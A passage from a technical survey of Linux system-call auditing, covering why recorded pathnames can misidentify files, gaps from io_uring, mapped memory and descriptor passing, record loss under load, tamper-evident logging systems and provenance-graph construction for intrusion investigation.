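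K23, the replacement that Gómez Moreno and colleagues built, first runs a program on harmless sample inputs and notes where its system calls come from. In normal use, it starts the program under ptrace to catch the early calls, then rewrites only the places it noted. SUD catches calls from anywhere else. On web servers and databases, K23 kept about 98% of normal performance, compared with 57% for SUD alone. In the repeated-call test, a call took 1.28 to 1.39 times as long as an unmonitored one, depending on the version of K23.

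K23 mainly improves completeness by catching calls that other monitors miss. None of the five groups of faults it addresses involves a pathname changing between the monitor's read and the kernel's. Gómez Moreno and colleagues also assume that some other mechanism protects the monitor's data from the program it runs in. Sturm, Schelfhout and colleagues provide such protection in *Secpoline* with a processor feature that restricts access to parts of a process's memory. They used it to run a version of the intrusion detector Falco inside the monitored program.

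Protecting the monitor's memory does not protect an argument that remains in the program's memory. But because the monitor makes the real system call on the program's behalf, it could copy a pathname into its protected memory, log that copy and give the kernel the copy's address. The log and the kernel would then use the same text, though another process could still rename the file before the kernel opened it.

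## Why a recorded pathname may not identify the file

A recorded pathname can lead an investigator to the wrong file even when the log and the kernel use the same copy of it, because other programs can change which file it refers to and different processes can start resolving it from different directories. An investigator therefore has to distinguish between the name a program requested, the path the kernel followed, and the object the kernel reached, which is an inode on a particular file system.

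### Name, path and object

Suppose payroll.txt is in /tmp/work and has inode 5002. A program can reach it through several pathnames, and its usual pathname can later refer to a different file.

| Situation | Name requested | Path resolved | Object reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current directory is /tmp/work | payroll.txt | /tmp/work/payroll.txt | Inode 5002 |
| A symbolic link leads to the file | /tmp/link | /tmp/work/payroll.txt | Inode 5002 |
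| The file has a second hard link | /tmp/list.txt | /tmp/list.txt | Inode 5002 |
| Someone has renamed the file and put a new one in its place | /tmp/work/payroll.txt | /tmp/work/payroll.txt | A different inode |
| Someone has mounted another file system on /tmp/work | /tmp/work/payroll.txt | /tmp/work/payroll.txt | A file on the other file system |
| The process has /tmp as its root directory | /work/payroll.txt | /work/payroll.txt inside, /tmp/work/payroll.txt outside | Inode 5002 |

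When list.txt and payroll.txt are hard links to the same file, resolving list.txt does not lead back to payroll.txt, as it would if list.txt were a symbolic link, because each hard link is a directory entry for the inode itself. Schaufler calls a file's hard links peers because none of them is its real name. Someone who searches the log for payroll.txt will miss any access through list.txt unless they also search for the inode.

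A process can also have its own root directory, set with the chroot system call. Mark Moseley, a system administrator who joined the mailing-list thread with Schaufler in 2012, found that Linux audit logged names relative to that root. When a process confined to /chroot opened /chroot/etc/password, the record showed /etc/password, which looks like one of the machine's own files. Moseley asked for at least a flag on such records.

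Containers make it harder to identify a file from its recorded pathname. A container is a group of processes with its own view of the system, usually including its own arrangement of mounted file systems. Eric Paris, a kernel developer, described an administrator who mounts a file system, starts a container in it and then unmounts it from the host's view. Inside the container, the file of password hashes is /etc/shadow, the same name as the host's own file. The container's file has no path on the host, so no tool could translate the recorded name into a host path.

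### Janus and the monitored process's point of view

The rules of the sandbox Janus identified files by full path, so when a program asked for ../foo, Janus had to resolve that to a full path such as /tmp/foo. At first it did this in its own process, outside the kernel, and Garfinkel reports that it got some names wrong.

Part of the difficulty was deciding whether to follow a symbolic link at the end of a path, since opening a link normally opens the file it leads to, but deleting a link removes only the link. Janus could also have a different root directory from the program it was monitoring, and two processes of the same program could have different roots. Some paths lead to different places depending on which process looks them up. For example, /proc/self/cwd leads to the current directory of the process using it, so Janus could get its own directory instead of the program's.

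Janus could make these name-resolution mistakes without a race, even if nothing changed during the call. Garfinkel's team fixed them by calling the kernel's own lookup function in the context of the monitored process, after the kernel had copied the name. Garfinkel concluded that such tools should never duplicate the operating system's work. An analyst's script that rebuilds full paths from a log does much the same job as the early Janus, with less information.

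### A deletion without its directory

Feuerstein wanted to log every change to a directory tree and found that standard Linux commands were enough to "break the audit trail". After his test program had opened /tmp/dir, it used the call unlinkat, which takes a directory descriptor and a name relative to it, to delete "file" from that directory. The deletion produced these entries:

| Record | Name in the log | Inode in the log | Actual path of that inode |
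|---|---|---|---|
| CWD | /tmp | None | Not applicable |
| First PATH record | /tmp | 58781 | /tmp/dir |
| Second PATH record | file | 56228 | /tmp/dir/file |

Anyone who joins the logged names gets /tmp/file, which the program never touched. Feuerstein could see the mistake because he had listed the inodes beforehand and knew that /tmp was inode 2057. An investigator who arrives later may not have such a list. The logged names would also have been the same if the deleted file had been several directories deeper.

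A 2018 exchange between Ondrej Mosnacek of Red Hat and Moore helps explain the wrong name. The audit code gets the parent directory's name by removing the last component from the string the program supplied. If that string is just "file", nothing is left, and Feuerstein observed that the log then falls back to the current directory. That is correct for the older call unlink, which starts relative names from the current directory, but not for unlinkat when it is given an open directory to start from.

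Programs such as `rm -r` use `unlinkat` to prevent races. They keep a directory open while they delete its contents, so another process can't redirect them by renaming the directory or replacing it with a link. This protection also makes the log harder to read.

The record still identifies the deleted file by its inode and gives the inode of its directory, 58781. If the directory still exists, an investigator can search the disk for that inode and find the directory's present name. The records of other calls contain less information. Moseley found that changing the permissions or owner of a file named relative to a descriptor produced only one PATH record, with the bare file name and no directory.

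### Searching back for the open

Feuerstein had traced every call his program made, so he could look for an earlier event that opened inode 58781. He found one that opened /tmp/dir, but still wrote that he was "not really feeling confident".

In practice, the earlier event may not be in the log. Published rules usually select writes and attribute changes, so they usually miss a program opening a directory for reading. The program may also have opened the directory weeks earlier, or received the descriptor from another process. Steve Grubb of Red Hat had raised the problem about five years before, and the developers of the time had told him to log every open. He thought this did not address the problem, because a system would have to record far too many opens in case one proved useful.

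Even the right open event may give an outdated path. If someone renamed /tmp/dir to /tmp/archive between the open and the deletion, the open event still shows /tmp/dir.

If the log doesn't contain the directory's inode, the investigator has to follow descriptor numbers instead, which is easy to get wrong, as Janus again shows. Janus recorded each socket's network protocol when the socket was created. A program could close descriptor 7, a TCP socket, and use the dup2 call to make 7 a copy of descriptor 6, a UDP socket. Janus didn't account for dup2, so it still treated 7 as TCP. Experienced Unix programmers had written that code, and according to Garfinkel nobody noticed the error until a rewrite several years later.

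### Proposals to record the directory

The kernel knows which directory a descriptor refers to during the call, so it could log its path then. Grubb pointed out that Linux already shows a path for each open descriptor under /proc. Feuerstein suggested building the path by walking up from the open directory through its parents. This works better for directories than for files, because Linux doesn't allow a directory to have several hard links. He was unsure that the result would justify the extra work on every such call, and proposed making it optional.

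Grubb (2016) made the request formally in *RFE*, an entry in Red Hat's bug tracker. Two years later, Mosnacek wrote a prototype that added a record with the descriptor's number and path. At first it covered only openat, which opens a file relative to a directory descriptor. Moore preferred to reuse the existing PATH record, but his one firm requirement was that an event's PATH records together be enough to determine each file's full path. The event in Feuerstein's log does not meet this requirement.

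Reusing PATH records was awkward. Mosnacek noted that a rename between two open directories can involve a base directory, a parent and a file name on each side. The existing record types distinguish parents from children, but none represents the base directory. He also told Moore that extra parent records would make the logs larger and would almost certainly cause problems for the programs that read them.

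### Logging the name, the path and the inode

Schaufler replied to Feuerstein and Grubb that "the pathname is not a kernel concept". The kernel keeps a file for as long as a directory entry or an open descriptor refers to it, so a program that has the file open can keep changing it after someone deletes its last pathname. In Schaufler's worst case, 4,000 processes open a file under 4,000 different pathnames, someone deletes all those pathnames, and the processes then change the file's permissions. The file has no current pathname to log for any of these changes.

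Although a pathname cannot serve as a permanent identifier, Schaufler accepted that it could be useful evidence if nobody treated it as definitive or unique. He thought the best an audit system could do was record the name requested, the path resolved and the inode. He said that IRIX, a version of Unix from Silicon Graphics, did this and also marked which path components were symbolic links or mount points.

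This would have solved Feuerstein's problem, because the log would have contained the name "file", the path /tmp/dir/file and inode 56228. For a symbolic link, the log would show both the link and the file it led to. For a hard link, the inode would connect list.txt with other records of payroll.txt. For a container, the log would still need to show whose view of the filesystem the resolved path belonged to, and Grubb suggested recording container identifiers for this reason.

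An inode number can also point to the wrong file, because the file system can reuse the number after a file is deleted. Suppose a program reads payroll.txt and the log records inode 5002. Somebody then deletes the file, and the file system gives the number to a new file, menu.txt. An investigator who later looks up inode 5002 finds menu.txt. Grubb warned that an inode might have belonged to five different file names between an event and the investigation, so the log has to preserve the name that went with it at the time of the event.

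The name and inode let the investigator see that Monday's record refers to payroll.txt. They are weaker evidence if the new file is also called payroll.txt. The investigator would then need the deletion and creation records to tell that the file had changed, so the log would have to be complete. Many file systems keep a generation number that distinguishes successive files with the same inode number, but the PATH records in Feuerstein's log don't include it.

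The device number, which identifies the file system, isn't permanent either. In Feuerstein's log it is 00:0e. The leading zeros mean that the kernel chose the number when it mounted the file system, so the same number could identify a different file system after a restart.

### A path that never existed

Al Viro, who maintains much of the kernel's file-system code, argued in 2012 that even a complete, time-stamped history of system calls isn't enough to reliably reconstruct changes to the directory tree. The kernel doesn't resolve a pathname in one indivisible step, and making it do so would require system calls to run one at a time, which Viro considered far too slow.

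For example, a program may ask for /a/b/c while others are rearranging the directories:

1. The kernel finds /a and then /a/b.
2. Another process moves directory b to /x/b.
3. A third process creates a file called c in /x/b.
4. The kernel looks for c in directory b, which it has already found, and opens the new file.

The program can thus open a file as /a/b/c even though no file ever had that path. If the kernel worked out the path afterwards for the log, it would get /x/b/c. The program did request /a/b/c, and /x/b/c is where the file was later, but only the inode identifies the file that the program opened. Viro added that deriving a pathname from an object isn't atomic either, so another rename could affect the logged path.

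Viro called relying on pathnames for forensics a serious mistake. Paris thought adding better paths would only make people believe they knew something they didn't. Grubb replied that when a record contains only "shadow", an investigator can't tell whether the file was in /etc, in a confined service's directory or in a backup, so any clue would help.

Grubb seems right about what to record, and Viro and Paris seem right about how much to trust it. Most directories don't move during an investigation, so a recorded path is usually correct and can save a lot of searching. But someone trying to mislead the investigator can choose when the path is wrong.

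The name can matter too. A login program trusts whatever file is called /etc/shadow. Software that changes passwords commonly writes a new file and renames it over the old one, so a search by inode would lose track of the password file after one change. Schaufler therefore wanted administrators to be able to ask separately about the file currently called /etc/shadow and about any file ever called /etc/shadow, though he doubted that many of them would notice the difference.

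### How Linux audit joins a name to an inode

The name and inode in a PATH record reach the audit code separately:

1. The kernel function getname copies the pathname from the program's memory into a structure in kernel memory. An audit hook adds an entry for it to the event's list of names.
2. The kernel looks up the name. The hook audit_inode finds the matching entry and adds the inode's details.
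3. If the call creates or deletes a file, the hook audit_inode_child handles the file itself and tries to match it with its parent directory.
4. When the call exits, the audit code turns the entries in the list into PATH records.

A mistake in the matching can produce a misleading record even when the kernel has the correct name and inode. *Kernel provides incomplete audit information when an existing monitored file is modified*, an Ubuntu bug report on Launchpad, describes how adding a line to /etc/testfile produced three PATH records instead of one, and the log identified the changed file only as inode 1582123. When audit_inode found no entry with both the right name and the right type, such as parent or child, it created a new entry without filling in the name. Moore corrected this in December 2014.

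A month later, Moore made a larger repair in *Overhaul the audit filename handling* (2015). He wrote that recent changes had "definitely broken" the matching code and that it could log duplicate names. His new code compared inode and device numbers when available, and compared the text of names only if an entry had no inode yet. Kernel code also created temporary name structures that disappeared before the audit code had finished with them. Moore replaced these with structures that lasted as long as anything used them.

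### Reused names and repeated lookups

The kernel sometimes has to repeat a lookup, for instance when a network file system reports that its information is out of date. Some functions then called getname again, which would have added a second entry for the same argument. In 2012, Jeff Layton added audit_reusename to prevent this. If the event's list already had a name from the same address in the program's memory, audit_reusename returned the existing structure instead of making a new copy.

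Gu (2020), in *audit: allow audit_reusename to check kernel path*, reported that `audit_reusename` could return the same structure for different files. Gu's software opened files in a loop and loaded each name into the same address. The kernel uses the returned structure for its own lookup, so if the report was correct, the program would have opened the first file again instead of the next one, and the log would have recorded this correctly.

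Viro replied that names are reused only within a single system call, so an ordinary loop of separate open calls shouldn't cause the fault. Moore (2020), in *audit: allow audit_reusename to check kernel path*, suspected that a modified Android or Huawei kernel was at fault and asked for a test that would reproduce the problem on the standard kernel. The report is therefore weak evidence of a fault in Linux audit itself.

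Mateusz Guzik raised a different possibility in *audit_reusename in getname_flags* (February 2025). If another process changed the file system between two lookups of the same name, the lookups could find different inodes. Guzik argued that the audit code would fail to record the second inode because both lookups shared one name structure. In a retried call, the second inode is probably the file the kernel acted on, so the log would have identified the wrong file.

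About an hour and a half later, Guzik withdrew the objection. He had read more of the code and found that audit_inode does handle the second inode. He didn't say in his follow-up whether the log then contains both inodes or only the later one.

Viro nevertheless removed audit_reusename for other reasons. Viro (2026), in *get rid of audit_reusename()*, explained that the function merged two arguments with the same address but not two with the same text at different addresses. A compiler may store identical strings once or twice, so the same source code could produce different audit entries depending on how it was compiled. The function also had no effect on processes without auditing, so they copied the name again on each retry.

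Viro changed the nine functions that could copy a name more than once so that they copy it only once, whether or not the process is audited. A retry in one of these functions can no longer pick up a name that the program has changed in the meantime. Linus Torvalds's main source tree now includes the change.

### Names missing from failed calls

Viro's work on this code raised the question of which failed calls should have a pathname in their records. *audit reporting (or not reporting) pathnames on early failures in syscalls* (Viro, 2025) uses openat2 as an example. The kernel checks the call's options, then copies the pathname, then reserves a descriptor. If the options are invalid, the record has no pathname because the kernel hasn't copied it yet. If the process has too many files open, the call fails after the pathname is copied, so the record includes it.

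Viro noticed that one of his patches reserved the file descriptor before copying the pathname. The change would hardly affect programs, but when a call failed because too many files were open, its audit record would no longer include the name. He considered keeping the existing order forever, allowing changes, or always copying names as early as possible. He preferred to allow changes, unless people who depend on audit records needed something stricter. No documentation specified the order, so an investigator couldn't safely conclude anything from a missing name without knowing which order that kernel version used.

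Changes elsewhere in the kernel can also accidentally damage audit records. *vfs fixes* (2025), a set of file-system repairs, included a fix for an audit bug that new path-lookup code had introduced. In July 2026, Jori Koolstra proposed another fix after finding that the kernel did not call audit_inode_child for some failed attempts to create a file through an open call. Koolstra, quoted in *vfs: call audit_inode_child() in lookup_open() on failure* (Moore, 2026), explained that other ways of creating a file call this hook before the attempt, so a failure still leaves an entry for the file.

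## Effects that leave no matching record

A record without a pathname at least tells an investigator that something happened. Some effects leave no record at all, or only one that a reader wouldn't connect with them. This can happen in four ways:

- The effect passes no audit hook, so the kernel has no occasion to make a record.
- Another process carries out the effect, and the record names that process.
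- The effect takes a route where the kernel could make a record, but developers haven't put a hook there or the administrator's rules don't select it.
- The kernel makes a record, but the record never reaches storage.

### Indirect paths

Garfinkel distinguishes direct paths to a resource from indirect ones. For files, the direct paths are calls such as open and rename, which most monitoring tools guard carefully. The tools often overlook indirect paths, although these may leave some trace:

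| Indirect path | Record that may exist | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Writing through mapped memory | The open and the call that mapped the file | Whether, when and where the program wrote |
| Shared memory | The calls that set up the sharing | Everything the processes then exchanged |
| Core dump | The crash | The name of the file the kernel wrote |
| Descriptor passed over a socket | The sender's open | The receiver's access to the file |
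| Helper daemon | The daemon's own open and the program's connection to it | What the program asked for and received |

Programs usually change a file by calling write, and an administrator can log each of those calls. A program can also map the file into its memory:

1. The program opens payroll.txt for reading and writing and receives descriptor 3.
2. It calls mmap with that descriptor, and the kernel makes the file's contents appear at an address in the program's memory.
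3. The program changes the contents with the same processor instructions it uses for any other memory.
4. The kernel later copies the changed pages to the disk.

Once the kernel has set up a page for writing, the program can change it repeatedly without making a system call. Faith's code logs the descriptor that the program passed to mmap, so an investigator can tell which file the program mapped. But a program that mapped payroll.txt and never changed it would leave the same records.

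Two processes can also map the same memory and exchange data through it. Garfinkel imagines one sandboxed process that can read sensitive data but can't use the network, and another that can use the network but can't read the data. If they cooperate, they can send the data out. The audit trail would contain a permitted open by one process and a permitted connection by the other, but nothing linking the two. Garfinkel notes that closing every such route runs into the confinement problem, the general difficulty of stopping a program from leaking data to other programs.

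Because no open call precedes a core dump, even a program that may not open any files can create one by crashing.

Hooks deeper in the kernel catch more of these effects than hooks on system calls, but not all of them. In *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026) examined Linux Security Module hooks as a source of records. These hooks cover most flows of information between files, processes and connections, but it is still unclear whether they cover all of them. Houssel and colleagues cite Georget and others, who checked which paths through the Linux 4.3 kernel code reach a hook. They found hooks missing for pipes, for repeated messages on a socket, for detaching shared memory and for splice, a call that moves data between descriptors. Kernel developers have since added some of the missing hooks.

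### Records that name another process

A process can use a Unix domain socket to send an open file descriptor to another process on the same machine. Suppose the sender opens payroll.txt as descriptor 3 and passes it on. The receiver gets its own number for the same open file, say 8, and can read the file without opening it. The only record with the file's name is the sender's. The calls that send and receive the message are also recorded, but those records contain the message's memory address, not the descriptor inside it.

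A careful investigator may notice that the receiver's history has no record of where descriptor 8 came from. But if the receiver had earlier used descriptor 8 for another file, and the rules didn't log its closing, anyone searching back through the trail would wrongly attribute the reads to that file.

A program can get data from a file without opening it by asking a daemon, a background process that serves other programs. Garfinkel's example is the Name Service Cache Daemon (nscd), which looks up entries in the lists of accounts and groups. A program sends nscd a request over a Unix domain socket and gets the entry back. If nscd opens the file to answer, the audit record shows nscd's process number and account. If nscd answers from its cache, it may have read the file hours earlier, so neither the process nor the time in the record matches the request. Matching requests with file accesses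 also requires knowing which input to the daemon caused which output.

Android apps routinely ask system services to act for them, because the system's sandbox keeps apps away from most hardware. They send these requests through Binder, the kernel's mechanism for messages between processes. *WOOTdroid* (Althaus, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes the system-call trail when an app sends a text message. The trail shows a call to ioctl, a general-purpose call for talking to devices, on the file /dev/binder. It doesn't contain the phone number or the text, or even indicate that the request was to send a message.

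Althaus and colleagues built a tool that captures the Binder message in the kernel and decodes it with a table of Android's method names and argument types. On Pixel 9 phones running Android 16, they reconstructed ten security-relevant requests, including the text message. They had not tried it on malicious software that hides its requests. They also say in one place that the tool captures the message when the call begins, and in another that it does so when the kernel copies the message for delivery. A logger that reads the message before the kernel copies it could record false arguments, as the old wrappers did.

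### Requests queued through io_uring

Since 2019, Linux has offered an interface called io_uring that lets programs request work without making a separate system call for each operation. The program and the kernel share two queues in memory. The program adds requests to open a file or connect to another machine, for example, to one queue, and the kernel puts the results in the other. A single call, io_uring_enter, can start many requests. In an optional polling mode, a kernel thread checks the queue for new requests, so a busy program may not need even that call.

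This makes input and output faster, but system-call tracers record little of it. According to *uringscope* (2026), which presents a tracing tool for io_uring, a system-call trace of such a program shows a stream of io_uring_enter calls but none of the requests they submit.

Linux audit had the same gap for a different reason. The kernel threads that carried out queued requests had no scratch area for audit, and because they weren't making system calls, they never reached the system-call exit where audit writes its records. If the kernel carried out a request during io_uring_enter, the scratch area existed, but a rule for open calls still didn't match because the event had io_uring_enter's system-call number. An administrator who had set audit to log every open call could therefore miss files opened through the queue.

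Linux 5.16 added the missing audit support for io_uring. Phoronix's *SELinux/LSM/Smack Controls + Auditing For IO_uring Comes With Linux 5.16* quotes the developers' request to include it, which also covered new security hooks for unusual features, such as running a request with different credentials.

*audit, io_uring, io-wq* (Moore, 2021) gave the kernel threads their own scratch areas and put audit hooks immediately before and after the code that carries out a request. The new record type, AUDIT_URINGOP, contains the operation number, its result, and the process, user and group IDs. In Moore's example, process 1204 successfully performed operation 19, which closes a file. The record omits the operation's arguments, so it doesn't identify the file. When an operation opens a file, the usual hooks can add a PATH record with the file's name and inode.

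Moore's patch includes a setting for each io_uring operation that can exempt it from auditing. It exempts reads, writes, simple sends and receives, and requests for file information, but not opening a file or connecting to another machine. An administrator can add a rule to record reads made through ordinary system calls, but no rule can produce an AUDIT_URINGOP record for an exempt operation. The practical loss may be small, because few published rule sets log reads. Moore warned that developers should take great care not to exempt operations that matter for security.

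### The dispute over user and session identity

The record of an ordinary system call identifies the account that originally logged in (`auid`) and the login session. Richard Guy Briggs, who worked on kernel security at Red Hat, wanted the new record to include the session too, along with the program's name and path. Moore replied that an io_uring operation doesn't necessarily have a session or an audit user in the conventional sense, and mentioned polling threads and shared queues.

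Suppose Alice's process creates a queue with a polling thread and shares it with Bob's process. Bob's process adds a request to open a file, and the polling thread in Alice's process opens the file. If the record takes `auid` from that thread, it shows Alice's login, although Bob's process made the request. If the record omits `auid`, it doesn't wrongly implicate Alice, but the investigator doesn't learn which login was behind the request.

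Moore's draft of 14 September 2021 contained `auid`, and the version he sent the next day omitted it. Omitting it is probably the lesser mistake for a shared queue. But most queues presumably serve one process, and their records lose the field that stays the same when a user switches accounts. The loss is smaller when the kernel carries out the request during one of the program's own system calls, because an ordinary SYSCALL record containing `auid` then accompanies the new one if the rules select that call.

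The other user fields can also mislead. They record the credentials that the operation ran with, and a program can choose different credentials for an individual request. The fields help explain why the kernel allowed the operation, but they are less useful for finding out who wanted it.

### What auditing the queue costs

People use io_uring because it is fast, so even a small delay per request was controversial. Jens Axboe, who maintains io_uring, tested an early draft of Moore's patch on a single processor core. Axboe (2021), in *audit,io_uring,io-wq*, reported these results, with no audit rules loaded:

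| Test | Linux 5.13, operations per second | With the draft patch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty operations | 31.05 million | 25.31 million | −18.5% |
| Random reads | 3.03 million | 2.89 million | −4.5% |
| Random reads with a polling thread | 3.03 million | 2.89 million | −4.8% |

An empty operation only passes through the interface, so the 18.5% slowdown, about 7 nanoseconds per operation, is close to a worst case. Axboe chose the read test so that the processor would be the limit rather than the disk, which makes the extra work more visible than it would be in most real programs. But the slowdown affected people who weren't using audit at all. Distributions generally build their kernels with audit support, and Moore noted that systemd, the program that starts most Linux systems, turns auditing on regardless of what the administrator has configured.

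The results apply to the draft, not to Linux 5.16. Moore later rearranged the checks and exempted reads from auditing, so the release should have avoided most of the slowdown seen in the read tests. Part of the speed came from making the audit record less complete.

Axboe also doubted that io_uring needed its own records. Briggs had argued that a memory-mapped work queue bypassed the system call. Axboe answered that the queue only delivers the request. A sibling thread of the original task then does the work, so the thread and the task remain related. The file-system code that opens the file might also make its own record. The log would then describe one open twice, and the extra entry would show only that the request came through io_uring.

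The point about related tasks seems right for a queue that one process uses, and the new record includes the process number that the program and its io_uring threads share. The point is weaker for shared queues, as the case of Alice and Bob shows. The point about double logging depends on the file-system code producing a record on its own, which Axboe said he was assuming. In Linux audit, that code mostly adds details to the scratch area, which the io_uring threads didn't have before Moore's patch. Without the patch, then, many requests would have had no record rather than two.

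### Calls that the rules do not select

A kernel with every necessary hook can still leave no record, because most administrators log only a small selection of system calls. In *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability*, Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) examined what common selections would miss. They collected 164 published exploits for Linux kernel vulnerabilities from the previous 15 years, extracted the system calls in each and compared them with seven sets of audit rules.

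| Rule set | Exploits with no logged call, out of 164 | Average share of an exploit's calls logged |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack techniques | 60 | 14.7% |
| NISPOM, a US Defense Department manual | 77 | 12.4% |
| PCI DSS, for payment card data | 122 | 10.0% |
| OSPP, a protection profile for operating systems | 77 | 9.8% |
| STIG, US Defense Department configuration rules | 77 | 9.8% |
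| Microsoft Defender for Linux | 80 | 10.2% |
| Rules from academic papers on secure logging | 11 | 15.4% |

Five of the seven rule sets would have missed more than 40% of the exploits completely. The academic rules would have missed only 11 exploits, but they covered barely more of the average exploit than MITRE's rules did. A rule set can therefore record part of an attack without recording nearly enough to reconstruct it. The exploits used 146 different system calls, so Gandhi and colleagues think good coverage requires logging every call.

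Gandhi and colleagues call their collection statistically small, since researchers find hundreds of kernel vulnerabilities each year. It also contains only exploits published on GitHub, which may differ from those used in real intrusions. The exploit writers weren't trying to evade auditing, so a determined attacker might leave fewer records.

Another limitation is that the comparison covers only the calls that exploit the vulnerability, which makes an investigator's position look worse than it is. The attacker also has to get onto the machine, start the exploit and do something afterwards. A rule that logs every new program would probably record the start of the exploit, but the shell makes that call, so it may not appear in the exploit's own code. A zero in this study means that the rules would log nothing from the exploit itself, but the intrusion as a whole could still leave plenty of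 records.

Gandhi and colleagues didn't run the exploits for this comparison either. They matched lists of calls, which can't show whether a record would have made sense or survived until someone read it. The study is good evidence that common rule sets ignore most of the calls kernel exploits make, but it doesn't show how often real attacks go unnoticed.

Logging every call with the standard Linux tools adds a lot of overhead and produces large logs. When Gandhi and colleagues tried it, the overhead for the database program Memcached was 261%. Even when they discarded each record immediately after making it, Memcached's throughput was 33% lower than without auditing. A one-minute test produced 2.2 gibibytes of logs.

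### Records lost under load

Records pass from the kernel through a buffer to a process that stores them. If programs generate records faster than that process can store them, the buffer fills and the system discards some. Linux audit is particularly vulnerable because it writes long text records of 200 to 1,024 bytes, and all processor cores share one queue. In a test by Gandhi and colleagues, Memcached made more than 66,000 system calls per second on each core. They estimated that the machine could pass about 32,000 64-byte packets per second to the audit daemon, but the average record was over 300 bytes.

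Houssel and colleagues measured the loss by running workloads with a known number of events, such as 50,000 new processes, and counting how many each tool recorded. SPADE, a research system that builds graphs of cause and effect from Linux audit records, lost between 91% and 99% of the events. eAudit, a newer logger that uses compact records and a separate buffer for each core, lost none.

The tests used each tool's default settings, so an administrator who enlarged the buffers might lose fewer events than SPADE did. They also ran the tools at high speed. A quiet machine may lose nothing, but an intrusion won't necessarily happen at a quiet moment. Althaus and colleagues point out that a single missing connect call can break the chain between a suspicious download and the machine it came from. They add that ftrace, a tracer built into Linux, silently overwrites older entries when its buffers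 are full. The log still looks continuous, so a reader has no obvious reason to suspect a gap.

### Removal before storage and synchronous integrity

An attacker who gains control of a machine can remove records of the intrusion after the events occur but before the system commits them to a secure log, as Paccagnella, Liao and colleagues (2020) showed in *Logging to the Danger Zone*. Earlier protections, such as write-once disks and remote storage, were built on the assumption that each event enters the secure log the moment it occurs.

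Their answer is a property called synchronous integrity, which requires that any tampering with a record be detectable from the moment the event occurs. Their system, KennyLoggings, provides it inside the kernel by attaching a tag to each record. A tag is a short number that only someone with the secret key can compute correctly. The process works roughly like this:

1. The kernel makes the record.
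2. It computes a tag from the record and the current key.
3. It overwrites the key with a new one, from which nobody can work out the old one.
4. It sends the record and its tag to storage.

An attacker who takes over the machine after step 3 finds only the new key and can't forge tags for earlier records. An auditor who knows the first key can recompute all the later ones and check the tags. The attacker can still delete a record, and the auditor will then know that something is missing but can't recover its contents. Paccagnella and colleagues reported an overhead of 8% to 11% on applications that produce many records.

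Later measurements of a related system were much less favorable. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, tested QuickLog2, which saves space by keeping one combined tag for a whole collection of records. It used between 15.9% and 895.1% as much extra processor time as the tested programs themselves needed. It also discarded most of the records under heavy load:

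| System | Tamper-evident | Records lost across seven stress tests |
|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | Yes | 31–98% |
| eAudit with tags added | Yes | 10–52% |
| eAudit | No | 0–4.9% |
| Nitro, by Zhao and colleagues | Yes | 0–2.2% |

Zhao and colleagues attribute losses of up to 98% to KennyLoggings as well, but they didn't test it. They measured the 98% loss in QuickLog2, which they chose because it had performed better than KennyLoggings in its own authors' comparison. KennyLoggings might well do worse. The stress tests used 16 threads to create as much load as possible, and Zhao and colleagues didn't measure loss for ordinary applications.

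QuickLog2 lost so much mainly because it adds its tags to the standard Linux audit system, which already discards records under load. Nitro computes tags separately on each core and uses much smaller records. In one test, its records averaged 24 bytes, compared with 850 for the standard system. Nitro's results suggest that logs can be made tamper-evident without heavy loss, although it monitors only 68 system calls.

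Records lost under load also make the tags harder to interpret. If QuickLog2's combined tag doesn't match the stored records, the auditor knows that the records have changed but not which one is missing or altered. A record that the system dropped after computing its tag would presumably cause the same mismatch as one that an attacker deleted. Nitro saves encrypted tags at intervals, which helps the auditor locate the problem but not determine whether an attacker caused it.

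Gandhi and colleagues propose a stronger property, synchronous availability, which requires the system to put each record beyond the attacker's reach before the event happens. Their system, OmniLog, sends every record to a small program that runs with more privileges than the kernel and keeps the records in protected memory until it can store them. It logs all system calls, and its average overhead across eight applications was 3.2% on an Arm machine and 3.6% on an x86 machine. The kernel still creates the records, so OmniLog can't preserve an event that doesn't pass through a hook, and records the kernel creates after an attacker takes control of it can't be trusted.

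## Which input caused which output

With an accurate and complete audit trail, an investigator who finds a suspicious file can look up which process wrote it, what that process had read and where those inputs came from. Tools can do this automatically by building a provenance graph, which links processes, files and connections by possible cause and effect. The links are uncertain because system-call records show what went into a process and what came out, but not how the process used its inputs.

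### Building the graph

King and Chen (2005), in *Backtracking Intrusions*, described BackTracker, a tool that starts from a sign of an intrusion and works backwards. It turns system calls into links that point from cause to effect:

| Event | Link in the graph |
|---|---|
| A process reads a file or receives data from a connection | From the file or connection to the process |
| A process writes to a file | From the process to the file |
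| A process starts another process | From the parent to the child |
| A process maps a file for reading and writing | Both ways, until the process exits |

BackTracker can't detect when a program uses mapped memory, so the last link allows for data flow in either direction at any time.

Suppose an administrator finds salary figures in report.txt at time 6, and the log contains five events:

1. Process A reads payroll.txt.
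2. Process A writes draft.txt.
3. Process B reads draft.txt.
4. Process B writes report.txt.
5. Process A reads menu.txt.

BackTracker reads the log backward, skipping event 5 because process A isn't in the graph yet. Event 4 adds process B, and from then on BackTracker considers only what happened to B before time 4. Event 3 adds draft.txt, event 2 adds process A and event 1 adds payroll.txt. The graph leaves out menu.txt because A read it after writing draft.txt, too late to affect the report.

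A forward search works the same way in the other direction to find everything that an event may have affected. *vCause* (2026), which proposes a way to verify the results of such searches, defines the result of a backward search as every node that has a path to the starting point. Its graphs have a separate node for each version of a process or file, so a search can start from the version that existed at a particular time.

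The rule is therefore that any output of a process may depend on everything the process read earlier. If the log is complete, a search using this rule won't miss a real cause, but it may include many things that had no influence.

King and Chen distinguished affecting an object from controlling it, and in BackTracker they applied the rule mainly to events that give an attacker a lot of control, such as writing to a file or starting a process. If BackTracker also tracked the reading of directories, a process that listed the files in /tmp would depend on every process that had ever created, renamed or deleted a file there. They argued that an attacker would find it hard to do anything useful with such weak influences alone.

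### Dependency explosion

Consider a server that reads one request and writes one reply, then repeats this until it has handled 100 requests. The first reply may depend only on the first request. The second may depend on the first two requests, and the hundredth on all 100. The number of possible dependencies is

1 + 2 + … + 100 = 100 × 101 / 2 = 5,050.

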